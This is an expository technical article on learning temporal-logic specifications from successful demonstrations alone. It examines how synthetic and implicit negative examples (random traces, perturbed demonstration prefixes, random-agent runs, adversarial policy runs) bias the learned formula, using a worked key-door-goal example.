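# Synthetic and implicit negative examples for learning specifications from successful traces

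## Successful traces, temporal formulas and the missing failures

Specification learning means inferring a formal rule for a task from recorded runs of that task. The rule is usually a formula in temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about what happens and when. Engineers use these formulas to verify hardware and software, monitor running systems and set tasks for robots. Writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone, and Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck in formal methods. Researchers therefore want programs that infer the formulas from examples.

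Most of these programs are designed to learn from both successful and failed runs, but often only successful runs are available. Synthetic and implicit negative examples stand in for the failures. A synthetic negative is a run that some procedure generates and labels a failure, without anyone having judged it. An implicit negative never appears in the data, but the learning rule, or a model of the person who gave the examples, excludes it. Some methods label random runs or slightly altered copies of successful runs as failures. Others forbid whatever never occurred in the data, look for the tightest formula that fits, or reason from what the demonstrator avoided. Each method adds an assumption about the task that the successful runs do not contain, and if that assumption is wrong, the formula is usually wrong too.

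### Traces, formulas and automata

A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each of which records the events or propositions that held at that moment. A demonstration is a trace that counts as a success. Take an agent in a small building with a key, a door and a goal. At each step exactly one thing happens: the agent takes the key (k), opens the door (d), reaches the goal (g) or does nothing relevant (n). A trace is then a string of letters, and any string is possible. Somebody who has a task in mind, the intended task, demonstrates it four times:

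kdgn, kdng, kndg, nkdg.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, whose runs have no natural end, so its formulas originally described infinite traces. For runs that stop, most of the learning literature uses the finite-trace version, LTLf, with the semantics that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in 2013. A formula consists of propositions, the usual Boolean connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and temporal operators, and it holds or fails at each step of a trace:

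- X φ ("next") holds at a step if there is a following step and φ holds there.
- F φ ("at some point") holds if φ holds at this step or at some later one.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at this step and at every later one up to the end.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that, counting from the present one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step.

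The example uses two formulas. GOAL is F g, which means the agent reaches the goal at some point. ORDER is F(k ∧ F(d ∧ F g)), which means the agent takes the key, later opens the door, and later still reaches the goal. To evaluate ORDER on the demonstration kndg, one works outwards from the innermost part, noting the steps at which each part holds.

| Part of the formula | Step 1: k | Step 2: n | Step 3: d | Step 4: g |
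|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | no | no | no | yes |
| F g | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d | no | no | yes | no |
| d ∧ F g | no | no | yes | no |
| F(d ∧ F g) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| k | yes | no | no | no |
| k ∧ F(d ∧ F g) | yes | no | no | no |
| F(k ∧ F(d ∧ F g)) | yes | no | no | no |

The last row has a "yes" at step 1, so kndg satisfies ORDER. The second row shows that it also satisfies GOAL. On the same trace, X n holds at step 1 because the second event is n. X g fails at step 4 because no event follows. The formula (¬g) U d holds because the door opens at step 3 and the agent does not reach the goal before then. G ¬g fails because the agent reaches the goal at step 4.

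De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always at some point φ" and "at some point always φ", which are different requirements on infinite traces, both mean on finite traces that φ holds at the last step.

The table has eight rows, one for each distinct subformula of ORDER. The number of distinct subformulas is the usual measure of a formula's size, so ORDER has size 8 and GOAL has size 2 (g and F g). Some researchers count the nodes of the syntax tree instead, which gives a larger number when a subformula is repeated. The two counts are equal for GOAL and ORDER because neither repeats a subformula.

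The language of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same language, and one implies the other if its language is a subset of the other's. For example, ORDER implies GOAL, because every trace with key, door and goal in that order contains a goal.

Formulas can also be compared with automata through their languages. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states and reads a trace one step at a time. The current state and event determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the trace if it finishes in a final state. A DFA for ORDER needs four states, which track how much of the sequence key, door, goal the agent has completed; any event that is not next in the sequence leaves the state unchanged. A DFA for GOAL needs two states. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, but some DFAs have no equivalent formula.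 De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of requiring a trace to have an even number of steps, which a two-state automaton can check but no LTLf formula can express.

### Learning with failures

In the standard learning problem, the learner is given two disjoint finite sets of traces, the positive examples P and the negative examples N, and must find a formula of minimal size that is true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, gave an early solution for unrestricted LTL formulas over infinite traces and remarked that the method adapts easily to finite ones. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, pose the same problem directly for LTLf.

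Without the requirement that the formula be small, a solution always exists but is worthless, as Neider and Gavran note. For any positive and any negative trace, a formula with a chain of X operators can pick out the first step at which the two differ, and a Boolean combination of such formulas separates P from N perfectly. But this combination only lists the data, so it gives no guidance on new traces.

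Neider and Gavran's program looks for an LTL formula of size 1, then of size 2, and so on. For each size n, it builds a large propositional formula whose variables describe an unknown LTL formula with n subformulas. The variables encode which operator or proposition sits at each node, which nodes are its children, and whether each subformula holds at each step of each example. A SAT solver, which searches for an assignment of true and false to such variables, then either finds one that meets all the constraints or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the program reads the LTL formula off the assignment and stops. Otherwise, it moves on to n + 1. The first formula it finds is therefore a smallest one.

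Suppose somebody watches a fifth run, kdnn, in which the agent opens the door and then stops, and judges it a failure. The only formula of size 2 or less that fits the four demonstrations and this failure is GOAL, which has size 2. If the failure is instead gnnn, where the agent gets to the goal without touching key or door, then F k, F d and ¬g (the first event is not g) all fit at size 2, and they mean quite different things. Neider and Gavran acknowledge that a sample can have several non-equivalent minimal formulas, and they impose no preference among them. With both failures in N, no formula of size 2 fits, but X F g (the agent reaches the goal at some step after the first) fits at size 3, although nobody intended that specification. ORDER has size 8, so the program can return it only when the failures in N have ruled out every smaller formula that fits the demonstrations.

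The exact learner described here must agree with every label, while a noise-tolerant learner may disagree with a few. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) starts from a noise-tolerant version of the problem, which is to find the smallest formula whose share of misclassified examples stays below a threshold, and extends it to traces whose individual steps may be wrong. Either way, the search takes a lot of computation. The exact problem is NP-complete, and Bathie and colleagues found that enumerating all formulas becomes impractical not far beyond size 8. After that, their tool only combines the formulas it already has with "and" and "or".

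Nearly all of these methods need examples of failure. Of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of methods, ten take both positive and negative examples and two take only positive examples.

### Why the failures are missing

Researchers most often give danger as the reason that negative examples are missing. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting negative examples could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. The paper also mentions black-box systems. If an engineer can only run a system and record what it does, every recorded trace is something the system can do, so the record never contains the impossible behaviours that would serve as negatives. Even where nobody would get hurt, making a robot drop things on purpose takes time and breaks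 objects, and a demonstrator asked to show how a task is done has little reason to show how it is not done. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reflects this practice when it says that robot specifications come from examples of "good" behaviour and "possibly also" of bad.

A failure need not happen, because someone who knows the task can judge whether a made-up trace would count as a success. Roy and Huang (2026) built a learner on that basis in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. It keeps all the formulas that fit the labels so far, constructs a trace on which two of them disagree, and asks a teacher for the label. When it compared all the rival formulas, the learner identified every one of 36 target formulas, and after an initial sample of ten labelled traces it needed on average fewer than seven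 more labels. The teacher was a simulation that knew the target, so this figure doesn't account for human mistakes or changes of mind. It still suggests that the amount of missing information can be small. A learner that has only old demonstrations, however, has no teacher to ask for these labels.

### What successes alone leave open

If N is empty, the smallest formula that fits is the constant "true", which every trace satisfies and whose automaton has a single state. Neider and Roy therefore call the problem of learning from positive examples inherently ill-posed. Letting the learner misclassify some examples does not help, because "true" already fits them all. Adding more demonstrations does not help either, because "true" fits those too. The learner needs a criterion besides fit and size to choose a narrower formula. Roy and colleagues, for instance, add a preference for formulas with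 small languages.

Neider and Gavran's grammar has no constant "true", which they treat as shorthand for p ∨ ¬p, a formula of size 3. On the four demonstrations with no negatives, their program would stop at size 2, where F g, F k, F d, F n and g → g all fit. The last of these is equivalent to "true". The program accepts whichever formula the solver happens to find, so it would return GOAL only by luck.

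There is also a limit on what any learner can identify from successful traces alone. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967, as Johnson (2004) formulates the result in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, that if a class contains an infinite chain of ever larger languages and their union, no learner that sees only members of the target language can settle on the right answer for every language in the class. LTLf formulas of unlimited size form such a class, since "the agent reaches the goal within the first i steps" gives a larger language for each larger i, and the union of these languages is the language of GOAL.

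Both GOAL and ORDER fit the four demonstrations. The demonstrator may have taken the key and opened the door because the task requires it or out of habit, and her traces would look the same either way. Of the 256 possible traces of four steps, GOAL accepts 175 and ORDER accepts 13. Intermediate formulas also fit, such as F(k ∧ F g), which requires the key but not the door and accepts 67. F n fits too, because every demonstration happens to include an idle step. A person would reject F n immediately because she knows about keys and doors, but the learner has only the strings.

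In a building where the agent can reach the goal only through the door, and can pass through the door only with the key, the same runs satisfy GOAL and ORDER, so the choice between them makes no difference. Roy and Huang therefore distinguish formulas that are equivalent outright from formulas that are equivalent relative to an environment. The choice matters when the agent can reach the goal another way, such as through an open window. Then 162 of the four-step traces, including gnnn, satisfy GOAL but violate ORDER. A teacher would rule out GOAL by rejecting gnnn, or ORDER by accepting it.

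## What it means to label an unseen trace as a failure

A program that has the four demonstrations and no teacher can still label gnnn a failure and continue learning, but that label is an assumption.

An observed negative, like the run kdnn, occurred, and somebody judged it a failure. Synthetic and implicit negatives lack that judgement. For example, *LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic negatives to train a neural model of robot tasks from successful runs alone. It copies the opening of a demonstration, fills in the rest with random observations and labels the random part a failure. The trace ndgn, where the agent opens the door without the key, can be an implicit negative, because a learner that prefers small languages and therefore returns ORDER rejects it, although nobody listed it.

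Some programs generate implicit negatives as actual traces while they run. As Neider and Roy describe it, Roy and colleagues' LTLf learner repeatedly finds a formula that fits, derives a new negative example from it if necessary, and so moves towards a more specific formula. These traces are still implicit negatives because they follow from the learner's preference for small languages. For DFAs, Roy and colleagues solve the same problem with an algorithm that generates no such traces.

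### The claim behind the label

Let L* be the set of traces that the intended task accepts. Labeling a trace w a failure means claiming that w is not in L*. This is a stronger claim than saying that w does not appear in the demonstrations, and whether it is true depends only on the task the demonstrator intended.

The person who judged kdnn knew the task, but a random generator doesn't, so its labels rest on a general assumption. Zhan and colleagues assume that failed sequences exponentially outnumber successful ones, so most random sequences are incorrect executions. They add that this holds in practice when each observation has very many dimensions, as camera images do. The assumption gives a reason to expect few wrong labels in the batch as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular label is right.

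Implicit negatives involve the same assertion, because a learner that returns a formula treats every trace outside the formula's language as a failure. If it returns ORDER when the demonstrator intended GOAL, it wrongly rejects all 162 four-step traces on which the two differ.

### Soundness and informativeness

A negative w is sound if it really is a failure, that is, if w lies outside L*. It is informative if, among the candidate formulas that fit all the labels so far, some accept w and others reject it. Suppose four candidates remain after the demonstrations: F n, GOAL, F(k ∧ F g) and ORDER.

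| Trace labelled a failure | Candidates that the label removes | Sound if the task is GOAL? | Sound if the task is ORDER? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kddd | none | yes | yes |
| nnnn | F n | yes | yes |
| ndgn | F n, GOAL | no | yes |
| kngn | F n, GOAL, F(k ∧ F g) | no | yes |

Labels that remove more candidates are riskier in general, not just in this example. Labeling a trace as a failure removes exactly the candidates that accept it, so the label is false if one of them is the intended task. So only a label that removes no candidates is sound whichever candidate is right. Even labeling nnnn as a failure is wrong if the demonstrator wanted an idle step.

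The same conflict arises in contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart, usually without labels for what is similar. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) propose that a good negative should truly differ from the reference item, and that the network should currently treat the two as similar. They note that the items closest to the reference are the most likely to belong to the same class, so the harm from false negatives grows as the negatives get harder. Their method therefore has an adjustable hardness parameter.

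Experiments on the same kind of learning support both parts of the argument. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) reports that the network needed the hardest 5% or so of the negatives and could do without the rest. But the very hardest negatives made the network worse, which the paper attributes to many of them belonging to the same class as the reference item.

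In text retrieval, where a model learns to match queries with passages, *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find relevant passages that the training data listed as irrelevant. Relabelling these as relevant raised two retrieval models' scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on one standard benchmark and by 1.7 to 1.8 on another. The gains are modest, and *ARHN* (2026) still describes false negatives as a persistent source of noise in the field. Networks like these average over very many examples, so a wrong label shifts them slightly, but some learners of temporal formulas are much more sensitive to wrong labels.

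### The false-failure rate

A generator of synthetic negatives draws traces from some distribution Q, the reference distribution. Write q(w) for the probability that it draws w. The false-failure rate is the probability that a trace drawn from Q satisfies the intended task:

ε = Σ q(w), summed over all w in L*.

If the generator draws m traces independently, and each has probability ε of being a false failure, the chance of drawing at least one false failure is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 draws and 95% for 300.

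The rate depends on L*, which the learner is trying to find, so it can't be computed from the demonstrations, only under each candidate for L*. For uniformly random four-step traces, it is 68% if the task is GOAL and 5% if the task is ORDER. Moving Q closer to the demonstrations to get more informative negatives usually raises the rate. No procedure draws implicit negatives, so they have no such rate until someone chooses a distribution to measure them with.

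### One false failure and an exact learner

Suppose the demonstrator had GOAL in mind and a generator labels ndgn a failure. GOAL is true of ndgn, so an exact learner must discard GOAL and every formula it implies. Further data cannot bring GOAL back, because new examples only add conditions.

As long as no trace appears among both the positives and the negatives, some formula separates them, and the learner returns the smallest one without a warning. With the four demonstrations and ndgn, the only formula of size 2 that fits is F k, which requires the agent to take the key at some point. This formula accepts knnn, in which the agent never reaches the goal, and rejects gnnn, in which it does. If somebody later adds gnnn as a success, F k no longer fits, but the learner must still reject ndgn. One formula that fits is n → F k, which requires an agent that idles at the first step to take the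 key at some point, a rule the demonstrator did not intend.

Uninformative labels do far less damage. A thousand copies of kddd would cost the learner some time and leave the candidates untouched.

Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, measured how wrong labels affect an exact learner. They generated 148 samples from 12 known formulas, changed the labels of 5% of the traces, and compared Neider and Gavran's exact method with a version that may misclassify up to 10%. The tolerant version ran orders of magnitude faster and usually found a formula when the exact method exceeded the 900-second limit. Wrong labels force an exact learner towards larger formulas, which take longer to find. The wrong labels presumably included false successes as well as false failures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of false failures.

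### What the best classifier learns

Many methods train a classifier to separate demonstrations from synthetic negatives, allowing some mistakes. For these methods, we can work out what the best possible classifier would do.

Let p(w) be the probability that the demonstrator produces w. Suppose that a share s of the training data consists of demonstrations and the rest of synthetic negatives. A trace picked at random from the data is then w, as a demonstration, with probability s·p(w), and w, as a synthetic negative, with probability (1 − s)·q(w). A classifier that accepts w makes a mistake with probability (1 − s)·q(w). If it rejects w, the probability of a mistake is s·p(w). The best classifier chooses the smaller error for each trace separately, so it accepts w when s·p(w) > (1 − s)·q(w), or equivalently when

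p(w) / q(w) > (1 − s) / s.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved this for general distributions. They wanted to justify a common way to find unusual data points, which is to generate artificial points, label them anomalies and train an ordinary classifier. They also showed that the error of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, approaches the best possible error as the amount of data grows. They warn that the justification holds only when the artificial points are drawn from the chosen reference distribution and the classifier is adjusted to it.

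The condition does not include the intended task. The classifier accepts traces that the demonstrator produces often relative to the generator, and L* matters only through its influence on the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator intends GOAL, takes each of the four familiar routes 24% of the time, and climbs in through the window, gnnn, the remaining 4%. We can compare a uniform generator with one that picks evenly among ten traces in which the agent reaches the goal without the key, including gnnn and ndgn.

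| Trace | p(w) | p(w)/q(w), uniform generator | p(w)/q(w), shortcut generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| kdgn | 0.24 | 61 | unlimited, since q(w) = 0 |
| gnnn | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |
| ndgn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnnn | 0 | 0 | undefined, since p(w) = q(w) = 0 |

If demonstrations make up half of the data, the threshold is 1. The best classifier then accepts gnnn when the negatives are uniform and rejects it when they come from the shortcut generator, even though the demonstrations are the same. It rejects ndgn in both cases because this demonstrator never produces it. The shortcut generator provides no evidence about nnnn, so its label depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

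The ratio of negatives to demonstrations also affects what the classifier accepts. With 11 uniform negatives per demonstration, the threshold rises to 11 and the classifier stops accepting gnnn. With 62, it stops accepting the familiar routes too and rejects everything. Adding synthetic negatives to cover the space of failures more thoroughly therefore also makes the definition of success stricter, unless the demonstrations get more weight.

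The best classifier recovers the task exactly if the demonstrator produces successful traces in the same proportions as the generator, as if she drew from Q and threw away the failures. Then p(w)/q(w) is 1/ε for every success and 0 for every failure, where ε is the share of synthetic negatives that are really successes. Since ε is less than 1, a classifier trained on half demonstrations and half synthetic negatives accepts all the successes and nothing else. The false negatives don't change this result because the demonstrations cover the successes so well, but four demonstrations of one routine would provide far less coverage.

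### A wrong reference distribution can go unnoticed

Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, used artificial outliers as negatives to choose two settings that control how tightly a classifier's boundary fits a single class of data. They scattered the outliers evenly in and around the data and chose the settings that gave the lowest average of the share of real data rejected and the share of outliers accepted. They accepted that some outliers would fall inside the class.

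They tested this on images of textures, where they knew which pixels belonged to the class. With 160 features per pixel, almost none of the 100,000 artificial outliers landed inside the boundary, so the tuning did not tighten it, and the classifier accepted 42% of the real outliers. With 12 features, it accepted 16%. When they kept the 12 features but spread the artificial outliers through a box instead of a sphere, it accepted 51%, because most of the box lay too far from the data to be useful for tuning.

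The classifier did worse on Tax and Duin's third image. It looked good when tested on artificial outliers, accepting about 10% of them while rejecting 8% of the real class, but it accepted 99% of the real outliers. These came from a texture made of shorter versions of the same straws, and their pixels lay in the middle of the class. The tuning procedure could not have revealed this. Tax and Duin write that such a deviation "can never be detected without the use of negative examples", by which they mean real ones.

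Steinwart and colleagues explain when the choice of Q can be wrong. If "anomalous" simply means rare compared with Q, then Q and the threshold define the word, and the choice cannot be mistaken. But if each item has a true label that nobody has recorded, the choice of Q is a guess about those labels, and a classifier can do almost perfectly on the problem it trained on and badly on the real one. Specification learning is the second case, because the demonstrator had a task in mind before anyone chose Q. High accuracy in separating demonstrations from synthetic negatives is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the task.

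### When a temporal formula replaces the free classifier

The best classifier above judges every trace separately. A formula accepts or rejects whole groups of traces together, and short formulas can express only some groupings. Let p(L) and q(L) be the total probabilities that the demonstrator and the generator give to the traces in a formula's language L. The formula's error on the mixed data is

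s·(1 − p(L)) + (1 − s)·q(L),

and the formula with the smallest error is the one with the largest value of

p(L) − t·q(L), where t = (1 − s)/s.

Steinwart and colleagues derive the same relation for classifiers in general. Statisticians call the quantity excess mass. Formulas that accept everything the demonstrator does all have p(L) = 1, so they differ only in q(L). The learner therefore chooses the one that accepts the fewest synthetic traces, whatever task the demonstrator had in mind. If she uses only the four familiar routes and the negatives are uniform, ORDER scores higher than GOAL even when her task is GOAL.

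The grouping can also override evidence that a free classifier would use. In the example where the demonstrator climbs through the window 4% of the time, with uniform negatives and demonstrations as half of the data, the free classifier accepts gnnn because its ratio of 10 is well above the threshold of 1. A learner that must choose between the two formulas can accept gnnn only by choosing GOAL, which also accepts 161 other traces that ORDER rejects. Scored by the share of demonstrations accepted minus the share of negatives accepted, GOAL gets 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 and ORDER gets 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91. The learner therefore picks ORDER and treats the window runs as errors. It would choose GOAL only if demonstrations made up more than about 94% of the data.

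Restricted shapes can also prevent memorisation. If the demonstrator uses only the four familiar routes, the best free classifier accepts those four traces and no others. ORDER also accepts nine four-step traces that she never showed, such as gkdg, because no formula of its shape accepts only the four routes. This generalisation depends on a limit on formula size, since a long enough formula can list the demonstrations one by one.

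The limit on formula size affects the result as much as Q does. With uniform negatives, balanced data and a size bound of 3, the formula with the smallest error is n U k, meaning the agent idles until it takes the key. This formula does not include the goal, and it accepts 85 of the 256 traces, while GOAL accepts 175. Its error is smallest because the demonstrator never opened the door or reached the goal before taking the key, and no formula that short can express more of her routine.

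## Random traces labelled as failures

The simplest way to produce negative examples is to generate traces at random and label them all as failures. Some programs draw each event with equal probability from the alphabet, the set of possible events. Others let an agent act at random in the task's environment, or run the learner's current policy (its rule for choosing actions). None of these generators takes the intended task into account, so the share of wrong labels depends on how often they complete it by accident.

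### Uniform sequences of events

Of the 256 four-step traces, GOAL accepts 175, all but the 3⁴ = 81 that contain no g. ORDER accepts the 13 that contain k, d and g in that order, plus one extra symbol. If the extra symbol comes last, it can be anything, which gives four traces. If it comes just before k, d or g, it can be any symbol except the one it precedes, to avoid counting the same trace twice. That gives three traces for each of the three positions, so the total is 4 + 3 × 3 = 13.

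The false-failure rate of uniform negatives is 68% for GOAL and 5% for ORDER. The chance that ten of them include no false failure is therefore (81/256)¹⁰, or about 0.00001, for GOAL and (243/256)¹⁰, or about 0.59, for ORDER.

An exact learner with ten uniform negatives therefore discards GOAL almost every time, even when GOAL is correct. It also discards most other short formulas, including even n U k, the tightest formula of size 3 that fits the demonstrations, which it discards more than 98% of the time.

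The false-failure rate also depends on trace length. The table gives the share of uniform traces that satisfy each formula, which is the false-failure rate if that formula is the task. The formula in the last row prohibits x, one of the four events, from ever happening.

| Task | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 68% | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| ORDER | 5% | 32% | 61% | 91% |
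| G ¬x | 32% | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

A longer random trace is more likely to do what a task requires, and also more likely to do what a prohibition forbids. Uniform negatives therefore work well for prohibitions that apply at every step and for exact sequences that leave little spare time. They work poorly for tasks like GOAL, where the agent can reach the goal by any route, and for ORDER once the traces are long enough.

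A larger alphabet reduces the error rate. With 100 symbols instead of four, only 4% of four-step traces satisfy GOAL and about four in a million satisfy ORDER. But 89% of the traces then contain no key, door or goal, so they are correctly labelled as failures under either task but are uninformative.

### Keeping the opening of a demonstration

Zhan and colleagues use a less random generator to train LATMOS. For each demonstration, the program goes through these steps:

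1. It picks a step of the demonstration and copies everything up to and including that step.
2. It draws the remaining steps independently and uniformly from the alphabet, so that the new trace is as long as the original.
3. It gives every copied step the label 1 and every drawn step the label 0.
4. It repeats this for each step of the demonstration, and adds the original demonstration with the label 1 on every step.

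The network reads a trace one step at a time. After each step it estimates the probability that the sequence so far is a correct execution, and training moves these estimates towards the labels. For the demonstration kdng, the program might produce the following traces.

| Copied | Drawn | Labels | Satisfies GOAL? | Satisfies ORDER? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | gnn | 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| kd | kd | 1, 1, 0, 0 | no | no |
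| kdn | g | 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes |

The last row reproduces the demonstration and labels its final step 0. With four symbols, a random one-step ending matches the demonstrated one a quarter of the time. If the program draws one random ending for each of the twelve possible cuts in the four demonstrations, the chance that at least one trace exactly copies a demonstration is 82%. If that happens, an exact learner that takes these traces as negatives will find no formula, because no formula both accepts and rejects the same trace.

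Removing the copies is easy but leaves the other false failures. If the program copies kdg from the first demonstration, the remaining possible endings give kdgk, kdgd and kdgg, all of which satisfy both tasks. Averaged over the twelve cuts, 48% of the traces satisfy GOAL and 27% satisfy ORDER. The ORDER rate is about five times the rate for fully uniform traces, because the copied opening often already contains the key and the door.

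A neural network can learn despite some contradictory labels. At the last step of kdgn, the random endings supply an average of about 0.42 labels of 0 for each label of 1 from the demonstration, so the network can still learn to accept kdgn. But kdgk gets only 0 labels, so the network learns to reject a run that differs from a demonstration only in what the agent does after reaching the goal. Both results follow from the ratio rule for the best classifier.

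The program always copies the first step, and all four demonstrations begin with k or n, so none of the negatives it generates begins with g. The network therefore gets no label for gnnn, the run through the window, although labelling that run would be one of the easiest ways to tell GOAL from ORDER.

As the table of lengths shows, whether most random sequences are incorrect executions, as these labels assume, depends on the task as well as on the size of the alphabet. That assumption concerns only the 0 labels. The 1 labels are also a problem, because the copied openings are unfinished. Zhan and colleagues define an automaton's accepting states as the states in which the task is complete, but kd is labelled 1 and completes neither GOAL nor ORDER. Of the 16 step labels on the four original demonstrations, 11 are for sequences in which the agent has not yet reached the goal.

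The label 1 could instead mean "still on track". Some zeros would then be wrong, because an agent that has done nothing useful so far can still satisfy GOAL or ORDER if it has time to continue. The labels would be consistent for a task made up only of prohibitions, such as "do not open the door before taking the key", because a run satisfies such a rule until the agent breaks it, and the agent cannot undo the violation later.

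Some evidence suggests that how a program labels unfinished runs matters. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow written instructions in a small grid world. A network learned to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own runs, and the agent earned a reward when the network classified its run as a demonstration. When the training data also included unfinished runs, with openings of demonstrations as positives and openings of the agent's runs as negatives, the agent's success rate fell on all three tasks, from 98.7% to 93.6%, from 98.2% to 95.3% and from 94.9% to 85.0%. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble telling a short opening of a demonstration from a failed run, and they recommend treating unfinished demonstrations as negatives. Their training method differs from that of Zhan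 and colleagues, so this is only indirect evidence against the prefix rule.

The LATMOS experiments don't settle the matter either. Zhan and colleagues know the correct automaton only in their tests on random LTL formulas, where they used no synthetic negatives. They did use them for videos of people cooking or repairing bicycles, drawing random points from the space of numerical features that a pretrained network extracts from video. These points may not resemble any real scene, so a model might reject them for looking unnatural without learning much about the order of the steps.

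### Random behaviour in the environment

A uniformly sampled sequence can also be physically impossible. Suppose the window is shut, so the agent can open the door only after taking the key and reach the goal only after opening the door. Then only 51 of the 256 four-step strings are possible. A formula that describes only the building's physical rules, and nothing the demonstrator wanted, can reject the other 205.

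One example is the formula n U k, which requires the agent to idle until it takes the key. In the locked building the agent can only idle before it has the key, so the formula holds for every run in which the agent takes the key. The table compares this formula with GOAL and ORDER on uniform strings and on runs of a random agent, which at each step chooses among the possible events with equal probability.

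| Formula | Uniform strings rejected | Random runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| n U k | 67% | 6% |
| GOAL | 32% | 88% |
| ORDER | 95% | 88% |

All three formulas accept the four demonstrations. With uniform strings as negatives, n U k looks twice as good as GOAL, even though an agent satisfies it by taking the key and stopping. With random runs as negatives, GOAL is far better, because the random agent also obeys the building's physics and differs from the demonstrator mainly in how rarely it reaches the goal. So a learner trained on uniform strings may use its limited formula size to describe the building's physics.

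Labelling random runs as failures still produces false failures, because the agent in the locked building reaches the goal by accident in 12% of four-step runs, and more often in longer ones. These runs also can't distinguish GOAL from ORDER, which agree on every run possible in that building. In a building where any string is possible, simulating the random agent is the same as sampling strings uniformly.

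Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, contrast demonstrations with random behaviour without labelling any trace. They assume the learner has a Markov decision process, a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The program computes the average result of random behaviour from this model, so it does not need to generate random executions. Roy and colleagues, whose own learners need no such model, still describe the method as distinguishing demonstrations from random executions.

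The comparison uses a violation cost. For an infinite run and a formula, this is the smallest number of steps that one would have to skip for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. The program computes the same cost for an agent that chooses every action at random. For m demonstrations, it then scores a formula by

(total violation cost of the demonstrations) − m × (expected violation cost of random behaviour),

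where lower is better. The program also prefers shorter formulas. A formula that is always true costs nothing on either side, so its score is 0 and it has no advantage over a formula that random behaviour violates. A successful random run does not eliminate a correct formula, as a false failure would with an exact learner, but it does make the formula's score less favourable.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a world with a good state and a bad one. The demonstrator always tried to reach the good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. The intended formula was "always good". When the program used just the states the demonstrator visited, it kept only "always false" in 18 of 20 searches and kept the intended formula in the other two. The two formulas had the same score, presumably because a demonstrator who nearly always fails visits almost the same states as an agent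 acting at random. When the program used the demonstrator's choices of action instead, it found the intended formula in all 20 searches. Comparing outcomes with those of random behaviour is therefore weak evidence when even a competent demonstrator rarely succeeds.

In their other test, a robot cleaned a room and recharged its battery. The intended formula was that the robot keeps vacuuming until the room is clean. The program never returned it, but every search returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". The second formula is shorter than the intended one and scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "the room is always clean" arguably describes the behaviour better than the intended formula, because it is simpler and leads to the same runs.

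Both intended formulas begin with "always", as did every formula the program could consider. The score would not work for GOAL or ORDER. In a building where nothing can trap the agent, an agent that wanders forever will eventually take the key, open the door and reach the goal. Its violation cost is 0 for GOAL and ORDER, as it is for the demonstrations, so neither formula scores better than "true". The table of lengths shows the same problem on finite traces, where random runs satisfy GOAL and ORDER more often as they get longer.

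The method is also slow. The version that uses actions took about nine hours per search in the cleaning world, which has only 77 states.

### Runs of the learner's own policy

Random behaviour rarely comes close to success in a complicated task, so a formula may reject all the random negatives and still be much too loose. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car at a red light. It is easy to record cars that run the light, but a car may also stop much too far from the crossing or keep speeding up and braking. Nobody can list every such mistake in advance, so the paper's method lets the learner find them.

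They use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous measurements. Its formulas can require, for example, that the robot's distance to some region fall below 1.5 at some point between steps 2 and 14. One neural network represents the formula and another represents the policy. If only demonstrations are available, training goes as follows:

1. A policy with random parameters generates runs, and the program labels them as failures.
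2. The formula network learns to separate the demonstrations from the failures.
3. The policy network learns to satisfy the resulting formula as strongly as possible.
4. The program labels the new policy's runs as failures, adds them to the data and returns to step 2.

Training stops when the formula network can no longer separate the two groups perfectly. Such a contest between two networks is called adversarial training. Its negatives are informative because the policy searches for any behaviour the current formula permits, including behaviour the demonstrator would never have shown.

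In a driving simulation whose data included some failures from the start, an early policy drove so fast that it had to stop a long way in front of the other car when a pedestrian crossed. None of the original failures resembled this. After three rounds, the formula included a speed limit for the middle of the run, which ruled out that behaviour.

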